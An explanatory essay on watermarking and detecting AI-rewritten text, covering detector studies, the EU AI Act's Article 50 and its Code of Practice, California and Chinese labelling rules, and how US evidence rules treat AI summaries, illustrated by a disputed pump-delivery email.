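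Watermark detection affects some writers more than others. In 2024 OpenAI said one reason it had not released a text watermark it had built was that detection would disproportionately affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to write. In the table, a native speaker who wants the commas fixed scores 0.5 and the Korean supplier scores 4.9, even though both decided what their letters would say. Detection would also fall harder on someone with dyslexia or a motor impairment who dictates notes and has a model turn them into prose.

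Anthropic tells such users that the mark doesn't indicate authorship or ownership, that readers can't see it and that it contains nothing that identifies a person. Bergmann, writing for IBM, which signed the same EU code of practice as Anthropic, rejects the comparison with a scarlet letter because only Anthropic's own tool can find the mark. Edwards is less reassuring and advises people whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy not to use Claude at all, which is easier for a novelist than for someone who needs Claude to translate.

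These reassurances depend on how the organisations with access interpret the results. Edwards compares the mark to a car's registration, which identifies the keeper but not who was driving. She worries that courts and platforms will forget the difference and treat a mark, or a missing one, as a sign that a text is deceptive or untrue. A person whose text is wrongly flagged also has to dispute a result from the company's own detector, and no company has published its detector's error rates for a whole population. At the green-list threshold of 4, a university system that tested a million unwatermarked essays would wrongly flag about 30.

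Some users fear that watermarks could be used for surveillance. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user in the text. However, a company could give each customer a different key and then identify which customer a text came from by finding the key that fits. *Watermarks Without Verification* concludes that no outside test could rule this out. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an audit of its keys could confirm that it doesn't.

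### Lost marks and false ones

Watermarks generally survive small changes and disappear when someone rewrites the whole text. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted about 15% of the words from marked texts, or inserted the same proportion of random tokens. A detector for SynthID-Text still scored a marked text higher than a human one more than 95% of the time. But the scores had dropped, so a strict threshold set on unedited text could still miss many of the edited texts.

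In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested two other kinds of watermark on texts of about 360 tokens. When a second model rephrased the texts, the detector missed 70% to 95% of them, depending on the watermark. When the team changed a tenth of the words, the detector missed between 1.5% and 34%. This fits Anthropic's statement to its users that light editing probably won't remove the mark and a complete rewrite will. A text can also lose its watermark when nobody is trying to hide anything, for example when one company's model writes it and another's translates it.

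A watermark that survives small edits can also mislead. Suppose Claude writes a letter saying that the supplier "can" deliver, and someone changes the word to "will". A detector would still find the watermark and connect the letter with Claude, although Claude never wrote that promise. A digital signature would no longer verify after the same change. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark with a stricter pattern that shows where someone has edited the text. The detector for the published SynthID-Text returns only a score for the text.

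Forgers may also try to watermark text that the model never produced, to blame the company or discredit a writer. In tests by Milis and colleagues, fewer than 1% of these attempts succeeded when the forger had no access to a detector, and about 1% at most when a detector answered only yes or no. When a detector gave a score for every word, up to 79% succeeded against one watermark. These results are a stronger reason to keep detailed scores private than to deny the public a yes-or-no answer. The team, mostly researchers at Meta, proposes splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for one of them. A forger who works against the public half leaves the two halves out of balance, and the company's private check caught most of the strongest forgeries.

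A genuine watermark can also surprise an honest author. If a publisher's editor ran the manuscript through Claude to smooth the prose, the book would be watermarked even though the author never used AI.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that no watermark can withstand every attacker, provided that attackers can judge whether a text is still a good answer and can make small random changes that have a reasonable probability of preserving its quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) points out that the proof also requires that small changes can lead from any acceptable version of an answer to any other without passing through a bad one. An open-ended essay may come close to meeting this condition. The condition is less plausible for a delivery estimate, which has few acceptable wordings, but such a text carries hardly any watermark to begin with. The theorem shows that removal is possible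 in principle under these conditions, but how easy it is in practice depends on how well real attackers can judge quality and how many changes they need.

### Software that looks for AI editing

Other software estimates AI use from style and needs no key, so anyone can run it on text from any company's model. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate how much AI had edited a text, using measures of how much edited versions differed from their human originals. The detection company Pangram built the method into its product. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero now classify texts as human, mixed or AI.

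AI editing is harder to recognise than AI generation. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with 273,420 versions that models had edited and about 40,000 texts that models had generated from scratch. The generated texts had a distinctly more varied vocabulary than the human texts across eight models and five kinds of writing, while editing raised the variety only slightly. Simple measures of style therefore distinguished edited text from generated text but were much worse at distinguishing it from human text.

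The main tests of the two commercial detectors used human texts from before ChatGPT and versions that models had reworked:

| Test | Text | Verdict counted | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Human peer reviews, 2013–2017 | AI | 0% | 1% |
| Saha and colleagues | The same kind of reviews, polished by AI | AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Saha and colleagues | The same polished reviews | Human | 74.7% | 10.5% |
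| Saha and colleagues | Reviews written by AI | AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts, 2013–2015 | Score of 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | The same abstracts, refined by AI | Score of 0.5 or more | 64.4% | 37.6% |

Both detectors work well on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but less well on text that mixes the two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors on 200 human texts from before 2022. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, looked at scientific conferences that let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. A large conference receives more than 75,000 reviews, so if every reviewer polished, a 3% error rate could lead to more than 2,000 false accusations.

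*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates for what looks like the same kind of help. Much of the gap probably comes from the instructions. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and discarded versions more than a quarter longer than the original, while Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose. The two studies also used different counting rules. When Saha and colleagues gave looser instructions, the models often added points the reviewer had never made, and Pangram labelled about 20% of the polished reviews as AI, arguably fairly in some cases.

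In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed verdicts as AI use and accepted low-confidence verdicts. People who want to deceive can also evade detection. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through software sold to disguise AI text, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

Style detectors can also mistake the way non-native speakers write for a sign of AI. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, along with versions corrected by human editors. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false alarm rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and cut another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Pangram and GPTZero were not among the 13. *Generative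 AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram's May 2026 version gives fewer false alarms on non-native English than earlier versions.

Even an up-to-date detector can give odd results on a single document. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports a small November trial of Pangram 4.1 in which identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. The detector also rated a published article as 93% human, although the article openly quoted long passages from ChatGPT.

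Newer research tries to be more specific than labelling a text "mixed". *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) separates a text's creator from its editor, so that a human text polished by AI and an AI text disguised as human fall into different classes. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI changed each word and how much. Given one edited and one unedited word, its model scores the edited word higher 88.5% of the time. The model hardly reacts to light corrections, which is appropriate because it is meant to measure the amount of editing.

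That amount is a poor measure of the damage, however. MixDetect learned from pairs of texts in which each surviving word had a label. Deleted words, such as the "most likely" missing from the pump summary, can't be labeled because they aren't in the new text.

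## What marking and labelling laws require

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text to comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to disclose that AI generated or changed certain content. It divides most of this work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as Google does with Help me write. A deployer uses such a system under its own authority, as a newspaper or the pump supplier does. People who use AI only for private purposes have no duties as deployers.

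The article is short, so most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The Commission wrote the guidelines to help regulators apply the Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Which rewrites a provider must mark

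Article 50(2) requires providers to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems produce in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that AI was involved. It doesn't require a visible label. Two exemptions matter for rewriting. One covers help with standard editing, which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication, for example through small changes to grammar, readability and format. The other covers systems that do not substantially alter what the user put in, or its meaning. The Commission's examples for text come out as follows:

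| What the AI system did to the text | Must the provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Corrected grammar and spelling | No |
| Polished it lightly, without changing its meaning, style or message | No |
| Translated it | No |
| Transcribed a conversation | No |
| Rewrote it so that style, structure and meaning changed | Yes |
| Summarised it | Yes |

The examples are sorted by type of task, which is only a rough guide to whether the meaning survived, since an accurate summary needs a mark and a bad translation doesn't. Claude Haiku reversed a student's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar, a task the table lists as exempt. The Commission's general test would catch that error, because it depends on whether a change affects meaning, style or intent, assessed case by case. But a provider has to build marking into its system before anyone uses it. It can attach a mark to the output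 of a "Summarise" button and not a "Fix grammar" button, but it can't easily predict that a particular correction will go wrong. Anthropic avoids the problem by marking everything.

It is also unclear whether a change of style alone requires a mark. Under the general test, an edit loses the exemption if it materially changes meaning, style or intent. But the example of rewriting that needs a mark mentions changes to style, structure *and* meaning. Gmail's Formalize button is supposed to change style but not meaning. It therefore needs a mark under the general test but arguably not under the example, so a cautious provider would add one.

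According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the exemption for translations became explicit only in the final guidelines. It lets providers spare non-native speakers the extra detection they would otherwise face. But a translated letter contains none of the author's own words, so its reader has more reason to ask for the original than the reader of a letter with corrected commas.

### How a text was made, not who made it

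Under point 73 of the guidelines, providers need not record or keep a full provenance chain. Under point 94, the duty concerns how the content came about, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator for marking. Point 94 sensibly protects people like the filmmaker in WITNESS's example, but it also means the mark can't help a reader who wants to know who the author is.

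Under the guidelines on Article 50(1), which covers systems that interact with people directly, an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the pump supplier's agent wrote to the customer on its own, the customer would learn both facts. If an employee properly reviewed the AI's draft and sent it, the employee would be the customer's correspondent and neither disclosure would be necessary. This is close to Duranti's view that the person who accepts the wording is the writer.

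### The Code of Practice

Companies can choose how to meet these duties. The easiest way to show compliance is to sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate, so regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods and should expect more questions. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

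For images, audio, video and text in a file format that can hold metadata, the Code requires at least two layers of marking. The first is signed and time-stamped metadata, which Content Credentials can supply, recording whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The second is an invisible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only the watermark, on the grounds that it can't carry metadata, although C2PA has a method for embedding metadata in such text as invisible characters.

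"Very short text" needs no watermark. The Code requires one for free-form text of more than 200 tokens, while acknowledging that detection is less reliable there than in very long text. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), reads this as a threshold below which providers may omit the watermark. Such a threshold is consistent with the low detection rates for short texts.

Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, except by regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. For watermarks in free-form text, a provider may limit access to detection to verified experts, because a weak result could mislead other people. Anthropic does this. Under the Code, the restriction is temporary and is expected to end when detection becomes more reliable.

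Three of the detection rules will matter to anyone who has to examine a text years later:

- The user of a detector can download a signed result with a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and the time. This would let someone prove later which wording they had tested.
- A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marks.
- A provider that closes down must give its own detector to the regulators. An archive would then have to ask them for help.

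Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a summary has to try one company's detector after another. Freshfields reports that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard interface that passes a query to the right detector, a readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector, a shared detector that several companies run, or another method that works about as well. A signpost would be hard to add to plain text without making the text longer.

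The Code does little to preserve the source text. Providers may log what their systems produce, but this is optional, and users must have control over what is logged. The Code states that this option creates no general commitment to retain prompts. The source text of a rewritten message is part of the prompt, so a provider can follow the whole Code and keep no record of what the author first wrote. Signatories should try to preserve metadata already attached to a file their system transforms. The Code also encourages them to record what kind of operation the AI performed, but recommends combining several operations into one entry, so a letter that AI translated, shortened and then polished might have a single entry.

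### The pump messages under Article 50

Suppose the exchange about the pumps takes place in May 2027, after all these dates have passed. The software companies are the providers. The supplier's tool only lightly polished the email, so its maker doesn't have to mark the email. If the supplier had written the email in Korean and translated it with AI, the translation would also be exempt.

The customer's summary line is different, because summaries are on the list of content that providers must mark. The guidelines exempt some business software, but only where the output is strictly technical and stays among a limited group of staff, with safeguards against wider sharing. A delivery estimate in an ordinary mail program doesn't qualify. The mail company could instead rely on the exclusion for short outputs such as single words, image captions and interface labels, since its eight-word line is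 no longer than many captions. But a caption describes something else on the page, whereas the customer took this line as a statement and booked a crew because of it. The guidelines are meant for content that people interpret and act on, so the summary is probably covered in principle.

It makes little practical difference who is right. The summary is far below 200 tokens, so the Code requires no watermark, and a line on a screen has no file to hold metadata. If the mail program exported the summary as a PDF, the company would have to add signed metadata, because the length exception applies only to watermarks. Otherwise the one message that misled the customer would have no mark at all, and the mail company would still have complied with the Code. The customer, like any affected person, could complain to a regulator, but the regulator would examine the marking, not the missing condition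 about the seals.

### Published text and the human-review exemption

Under the stricter rule in Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was involved, in a label that readers can see without any special tool. The guidelines define published text as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can read, and they exclude professional correspondence. The pump messages therefore need no label, but an AI summary of a town council decision on a newspaper's website needs one unless the newspaper qualifies for the exemption below.

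In one of the Commission's examples, the rule does not cover a chatbot's news summary if only the person who asked for it can see it. Apple's notification summaries look similar, because each phone's owner sees only their own. A false alert under the BBC's name could therefore appear on many phones without counting as published under the guidelines.

The exemption applies if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and a named person or company holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so a spell-check or a quick approval doesn't count. The publisher should make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. This is more useful than an AI label to a reader who wants to know who answers for an article.

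The Commission gives a human-reviewed machine translation of an article as an example that meets the labelling exemption. This implies that a website publishing the same translation without review would have to label it, even though Article 50(2) exempts the translation from marking. A publisher therefore can't assume that text without a watermark needs no label.

Under point 136 of the guidelines, the exemption no longer applies if AI substantively changes a text after the editor has signed it off. A newspaper whose website software shortens approved articles for phones would have to label the short versions or review them again. The same reasoning suggests that the exemption would not cover AI-written headlines that Google showed to European readers, such as the one in Discover that reversed PCMag's report on a drone ban. PCMag's editors had approved the article but not that headline, and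 Google would be the deployer because it chose to use its own AI system. The Commission says that platforms which only pass on other people's content are not deployers, but a platform that writes new headlines does more than that. It is harder to decide whether a headline about a wireless charger concerns a matter of public interest.

The exemption's weakness is that it can leave too little evidence of how a text was reviewed. According to Freshfields, deployers that follow the Code must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document their review procedures, but they don't have to record the review of each text. An archivist who finds an unlabelled article from late 2026 can't tell whether AI had no part in it, whether an editor checked an AI draft carefully, or whether the publisher broke the law. Recording the reviewer's name and the date with each article would settle this, and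 many publishing systems could do so easily.

Disclosure has also become less detailed. The first draft of the Code would have made deployers classify content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. The final version dropped that classification, though it offers voluntary icons for generated and modified content. In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than icons without one.

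### California and China

California and China have chosen different priorities. California's law covers AI-made pictures and sound and puts duties on platforms, while China's puts more weight on visible labels:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in AI text | Yes, above 200 tokens under the Code | Not required | Metadata in files; watermark encouraged |
| Visible label on AI text | On published text of public interest, unless a person reviewed it | Not required | Where the text could mislead or confuse the public |
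| Large platforms' duty towards marks | Encouraged to preserve them | Must detect, show and not knowingly strip them, from 2027 | Must check for them and warn users |
| Records someone must keep | Review procedures, for publishers that follow the Code and use the exemption | None for text | Logs for at least six months after giving a user an unlabelled copy |

California's law defines generative AI systems to include those that write text, but it requires a hidden disclosure only in image, video and audio content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that how to watermark text "is far less clear" than how to watermark pictures. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that wrote the Code's marking rules,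 who described those rules as "aligned" with California's. That is broadly right for images but not for text.

Where the duty applies, it requires more detail than the EU does. Under SB 1000, a law of 30 September (text in CalMatters, 2026), the disclosure must include the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. SB 1000 also extended the duty to systems with a million or fewer monthly users and dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

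The duties on platforms may help text more. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) introduced them for social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) has the current wording, which applies from 1 January 2027. Platforms must detect provenance data attached to content, show users what it reveals about the content's origin and, where technically feasible, not knowingly strip it. These duties refer to "content" in general, not only to pictures. So if the supplier shared a letter that carried Content Credentials through a large file-sharing service, the service would probably have to keep and show them.

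The protection covers digital signatures and data about the system that made the file. It doesn't oblige platforms to keep or display personal information, so the name of the employee who approved the letter could disappear while the name of the writing tool stayed. That suits the anonymous filmmaker, but it leaves a business letter with the less useful name, unless the supplier's own signature identifies the firm.

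China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an unofficial translation of them. Providers must put hidden labels in the metadata of files, and visible notices go at the beginning, middle or end of AI text, or beside it. The visible notice is compulsory only for content that could mislead or confuse the public, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. A national standard sets the form of the labels, such as the letters "AI", as described in Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

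A plain-text notice can survive when metadata is lost. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. If the customer's mail program did the same, the installation crew would see that the pasted summary came from AI. Anyone could delete the disclaimer, although the Measures forbid malicious removal. The Measures set no minimum length, so an eight-word summary isn't too short for a label. It is less clear whether a line that only one customer reads could confuse "the public". The Measures also lack the EU's explicit exemptions for editing and translation.

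Chinese platforms must also distinguish between degrees of certainty. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform tells users that it is. If only the person who posted it has declared this, the platform tells users that it *might* be AI-generated, and if the platform has only found traces of AI, that it is *suspected* to be. Users who post AI content must declare it. Unlike the European icons, these labels therefore show something about the evidence behind them.

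Users can ask a Chinese provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if its terms make clear that the duty to label passes to the user, and it must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The Measures don't specify whether those logs include the source text. If the pump supplier had obtained an unlabelled letter on 4 May, the provider could delete its log in early November, possibly before a lawsuit over a late delivery had started.

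## Authenticating a rewritten message in court

Suppose the customer sues the supplier in a US federal court for the cost of the idle installation crew, and offers a saved copy of the summary line as proof that the supplier promised to deliver by 12 May. The Federal Rules of Evidence determine whether the jury may see it. Most states model their rules on these, so a state court would follow much the same steps. The rules were not written with AI summaries in mind, but they work fairly well for the pump messages, mainly because the email still exists.

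### What the customer claims the line is

To authenticate an item in court, the party offering it must show enough evidence that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) sets a low standard. The judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could believe the claim, and the jury then decides whether to believe it.

Whether the line can be authenticated therefore depends on what the customer claims it is. If the customer offers it as something its mail program displayed on 4 May, an employee who saw it can testify to that, because Rule 901(b)(1) allows authentication by a witness with knowledge. If the customer offers it as the supplier's message, the employee's testimony doesn't help, because nobody at the supplier wrote, saw or sent the line.

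The pump email can be authenticated as the supplier's message. Rule 901(b)(4) lets a party authenticate an item by its contents, internal patterns and other distinctive features, taken together with the circumstances. In *United States v. Siddiqui* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted emails as the defendant's because they came from his address, included details that few other people knew, and used his nickname. The pump email comes from the supplier's address, refers to a shipment of seals that outsiders wouldn't know about, and has a valid DKIM signature from the supplier's server.

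Polishing removes one of these features, the writer's style. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the supplier's emails use "provided" where most people write "if", and only 3% of other people's do. Finding "provided" in a disputed email is then ten times as likely if the supplier wrote it. If everyone uses the same polishing tool, and the tool puts "provided" into 30% of the emails it rewrites, the word is equally likely whoever wrote the email and is no longer evidence of authorship. Sourati and colleagues found a similar effect when polishing removed nearly all the clues to a writer's age. A customer can't easily prove who wrote a polished email by its style, and a supplier who wants to disown a genuine one gains little by arguing that it doesn't sound like the employee. Both sides have to rely more on the address, the content and the server's logs.

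Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by describing it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Someone from the mail company could describe how the model summarises, but would then have to defend its accuracy, which the supplier's lawyer would challenge by reading out the email. Belem and colleagues also found that models often change how certain a statement is, even when asked only to paraphrase it.

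### Certificates and hashes

Since 2017, a party has been able to authenticate electronic evidence with a qualified person's certificate instead of calling a technical witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the qualified person normally certifies by confirming that the copy and the original have the same hash. The other side must receive reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

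A hash certificate would prove that the court's copy of the summary is identical to the file the customer saved, but it would prove nothing about the email. Mail servers add lines to an email's header as the message passes through, so the supplier's sent copy and the customer's received copy may not match as files. An expert comparing them has to compare the message bodies.

A certificate under Rule 902(13) could establish that the mail program produced the summary from the email at 10:05 on 4 May. But in May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, repeated an older warning that such a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

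### Original, duplicate or summary

Rule 1002 is a bigger obstacle for the customer than any rule on authentication. A party who wants to prove a document's content must normally produce the original. For electronic information, Rule 1001 counts any printout as an original if it accurately reflects the information. Duranti would call the printout a copy, but that distinction doesn't matter to the court. Rule 1003 usually also allows a duplicate, which is an accurate reproduction of the original, such as a photocopy or a screenshot of the email.

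To prove what the supplier wrote, the customer has to produce the supplier's email, which has the hedge and the condition in it. The summary line is an original only of itself, and it isn't a duplicate because it doesn't reproduce the email.

Rule 1006 allows summaries only of material too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, and the other side must be able to inspect the underlying documents. The rule would not cover a summary of the pump email, which is a single sentence. In a dispute over 9,000 emails, the customer might offer an AI summary under this rule, but a person would have to show that it was accurate, and the supplier could check it against the emails.

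The protection weakens once the email is gone. Rule 1004 accepts other evidence of a document's content if every original is lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed them in bad faith. If the customer's mail system automatically deletes messages after 90 days but keeps its summaries, and the supplier has not kept the email either, the summary could become admissible evidence of what the email said, and the jury would be unable to see what it left out.

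If the email survives and the judge lets the jury see the line for a limited purpose, the supplier can also use Rule 106. It lets the supplier require that the jury see, at the same time, any other statement, such as the email, that in fairness should be considered with the line. Since a 2023 amendment, the supplier can do this even if the email would otherwise be hearsay.

### Whose statement it is

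Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when an opponent offers them against that party, including statements by an employee about the employee's work and statements the party has adopted. The customer can therefore use the polished email against the supplier. The phrase "most likely" came from the tool, but the employee adopted it by sending the email.

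The exemption does not help the supplier, who wants to introduce its own email as evidence. The supplier can instead argue that the email isn't hearsay, because the words of an offer have legal effect whether or not they are true. The email matters because it shows that the supplier attached a condition.

The summary avoids the hearsay rule because a machine produced it. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so courts have held that machine output is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates that the program had added, because no person had made the assertion. The court treated concerns about the program's accuracy as a matter of authentication. By that reasoning, if a colleague at the customer's firm had written "Supplier will deliver 40 pumps by 12 May", the note would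 be hearsay, but the same words from a language model would not be.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under his proposal, courts would apply the existing hearsay exceptions to AI statements, so some could still be admitted. The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. This objection is weaker than it looks, since the hearsay exceptions exist for statements whose makers are not in court. For the pumps, Bellin's rule would produce a sensible result, because the customer would need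 an exception and none fits well.

The hearsay exception most likely to apply is the one for business records in Rule 803(6). It requires that someone with knowledge made the record or supplied the information, that the business kept the record in the ordinary course, and that making such records was regular practice. A firm that automatically saves every summary could argue that it meets the last two conditions. But the supplier was the one who knew about the pumps, and the model changed what the supplier wrote. The exception also fails if the opponent shows that the method of preparation was untrustworthy, which the supplier could show by comparing the email with the summary.

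The customer might also argue that the model only passed on the supplier's words, as an interpreter does. Courts sometimes treat an interpreter as a "language conduit", so that the translated words count as the original speaker's. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), a federal appeals court considered who had supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, the interpreter's skill, and whether people's later actions fitted the translation. Nothing suggests a motive to mislead here, but the customer's side supplied the software, it made a substantive error, and the supplier never behaved as if it had given a firm date. A faithful machine translation of a Korean email would do much better on this test, especially if the supplier had chosen the tool.

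The supplier can also adopt the summary unintentionally. If the customer had replied, "Good, we've booked a crew because you will deliver by 12 May", and the supplier had answered "Great", a judge could find that the supplier had adopted the firm date. Silence can count as adoption if a reasonable person would have corrected the mistake.

The customer can still offer the line to show why it booked the crew, because that use doesn't depend on whether the line was true. The judge can tell the jury to consider the line for that purpose only.

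| Rule | Polished email | Summary line |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a): is it what the party claims? | Yes, as the supplier's message | Only as a line on the customer's screen |
| 902(14): what does a matching hash prove? | The court has an exact copy of the email | The court has an exact copy of the summary |
| 1002: can it prove what the supplier wrote? | Yes | No, while the email exists |
| 801(d)(2): is it the supplier's statement? | Yes | No, unless the supplier later accepted it |
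| What can it prove? | The terms of the estimate | Why the customer booked the crew |

An amendment to Rule 801 creates a new risk for people who use AI to polish their messages. The Supreme Court sent it to Congress in April, and it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress intervened. Under the previous rule, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement generally counted as proof of the facts in it only if the witness made it under oath, for example in a deposition. Under the amendment, an ordinary email can count too. Suppose the foreman of the installation crew typed "the pumps should be here on the 12th", and his mail program changed "should" to "will" before sending it. If he testifies that he was never sure of the date, the customer can offer the email both to contradict him and as evidence that the date was firm. The mail program would have caused the inconsistency,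 but he could show that only if he still had what he typed.

### Rulings on altered and machine-made evidence

Judges have already excluded evidence because AI had changed it, most notably in *Washington v. Puloka* (King County, Washington, March 2024). Joshua Puloka, charged with shooting three people dead outside a bar, offered a bystander's phone video that his expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The prosecution's analyst testified that the new version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original and that the software had changed shapes and colours. The judge excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts did not accept the method and nobody could explain how the software had decided what to show. The original video was still available to the jury, which put it in much the same position as the pump email. The sharpened version, like the summary,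 was clearer than its source because the software had added something the source did not contain.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a witness in a New York trust dispute had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of the damages, but couldn't recall what he had typed into it or explain how it worked. The judge put the same question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability. The different answers illustrate Murray and Sternfeld's point that an AI system often can't repeat its output exactly. A pump summary generated again for the trial would not be evidence of what the customer saw.

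Rewriting also caused a problem for Anthropic in a copyright case brought by music publishers. Its lawyers had asked Claude to format a reference to a real academic article in an expert's declaration. Claude kept the correct link but changed the title and authors. In May 2025 the judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the reference. Formatting a reference seems harmless, and most people wouldn't think of it as rewriting. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a more recent multimillion-dollar lawsuit, in which an expert used ChatGPT to help write his report and this counted against him.

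Courts have also encountered outright fakes. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a fabricated video of a witness. The Advisory Committee's papers mention a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating a recording that had led to another person's indictment.

Courts have ruled differently on disputed recordings. The committee's minutes describe a New York appeals court that excluded a video as a possible deepfake, a convincing fake made with AI. The dissent objected that the majority was making parties prove their videos were not fake. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's word that a video was authentic despite a credible challenge. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes *R. v. Medow* (2025), in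 which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

An Arizona case bears more directly on authorship. At a sentencing in May 2025, a judge watched an AI-generated video in which Christopher Pelkey, the dead victim, appeared to address the court in words his sister had written. Nobody hid this, so the video deceived no one. In Duranti's terms, though, it had a writer but, strictly, no author, because Pelkey could not have willed any of it. An Arizona court has since overturned the sentence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

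### Rule 707 and the missing expert

Rule 707, one of two new rules the Advisory Committee has been working on since 2023, would cover evidence that a party openly presents as the product of AI. Rule 702 requires a human expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and a reliable method that the expert has applied reliably. That rule may not apply if a party instead offers a program's output, perhaps through a technician who only ran the program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a first version of Rule 707 that would hold such "machine-generated" evidence to the same standard.

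The public comments, 59 by the deadline in February 2026, were mixed. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. The committee's revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, partly to leave out faxes, emails and copies of phone data. Under the new text, the party offering the evidence must show four things:

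- The evidence will help the jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

Authenticating a rewritten message would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system to the judge. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as studies showing a low error rate. The party offering the message would also have to give the other side notice.

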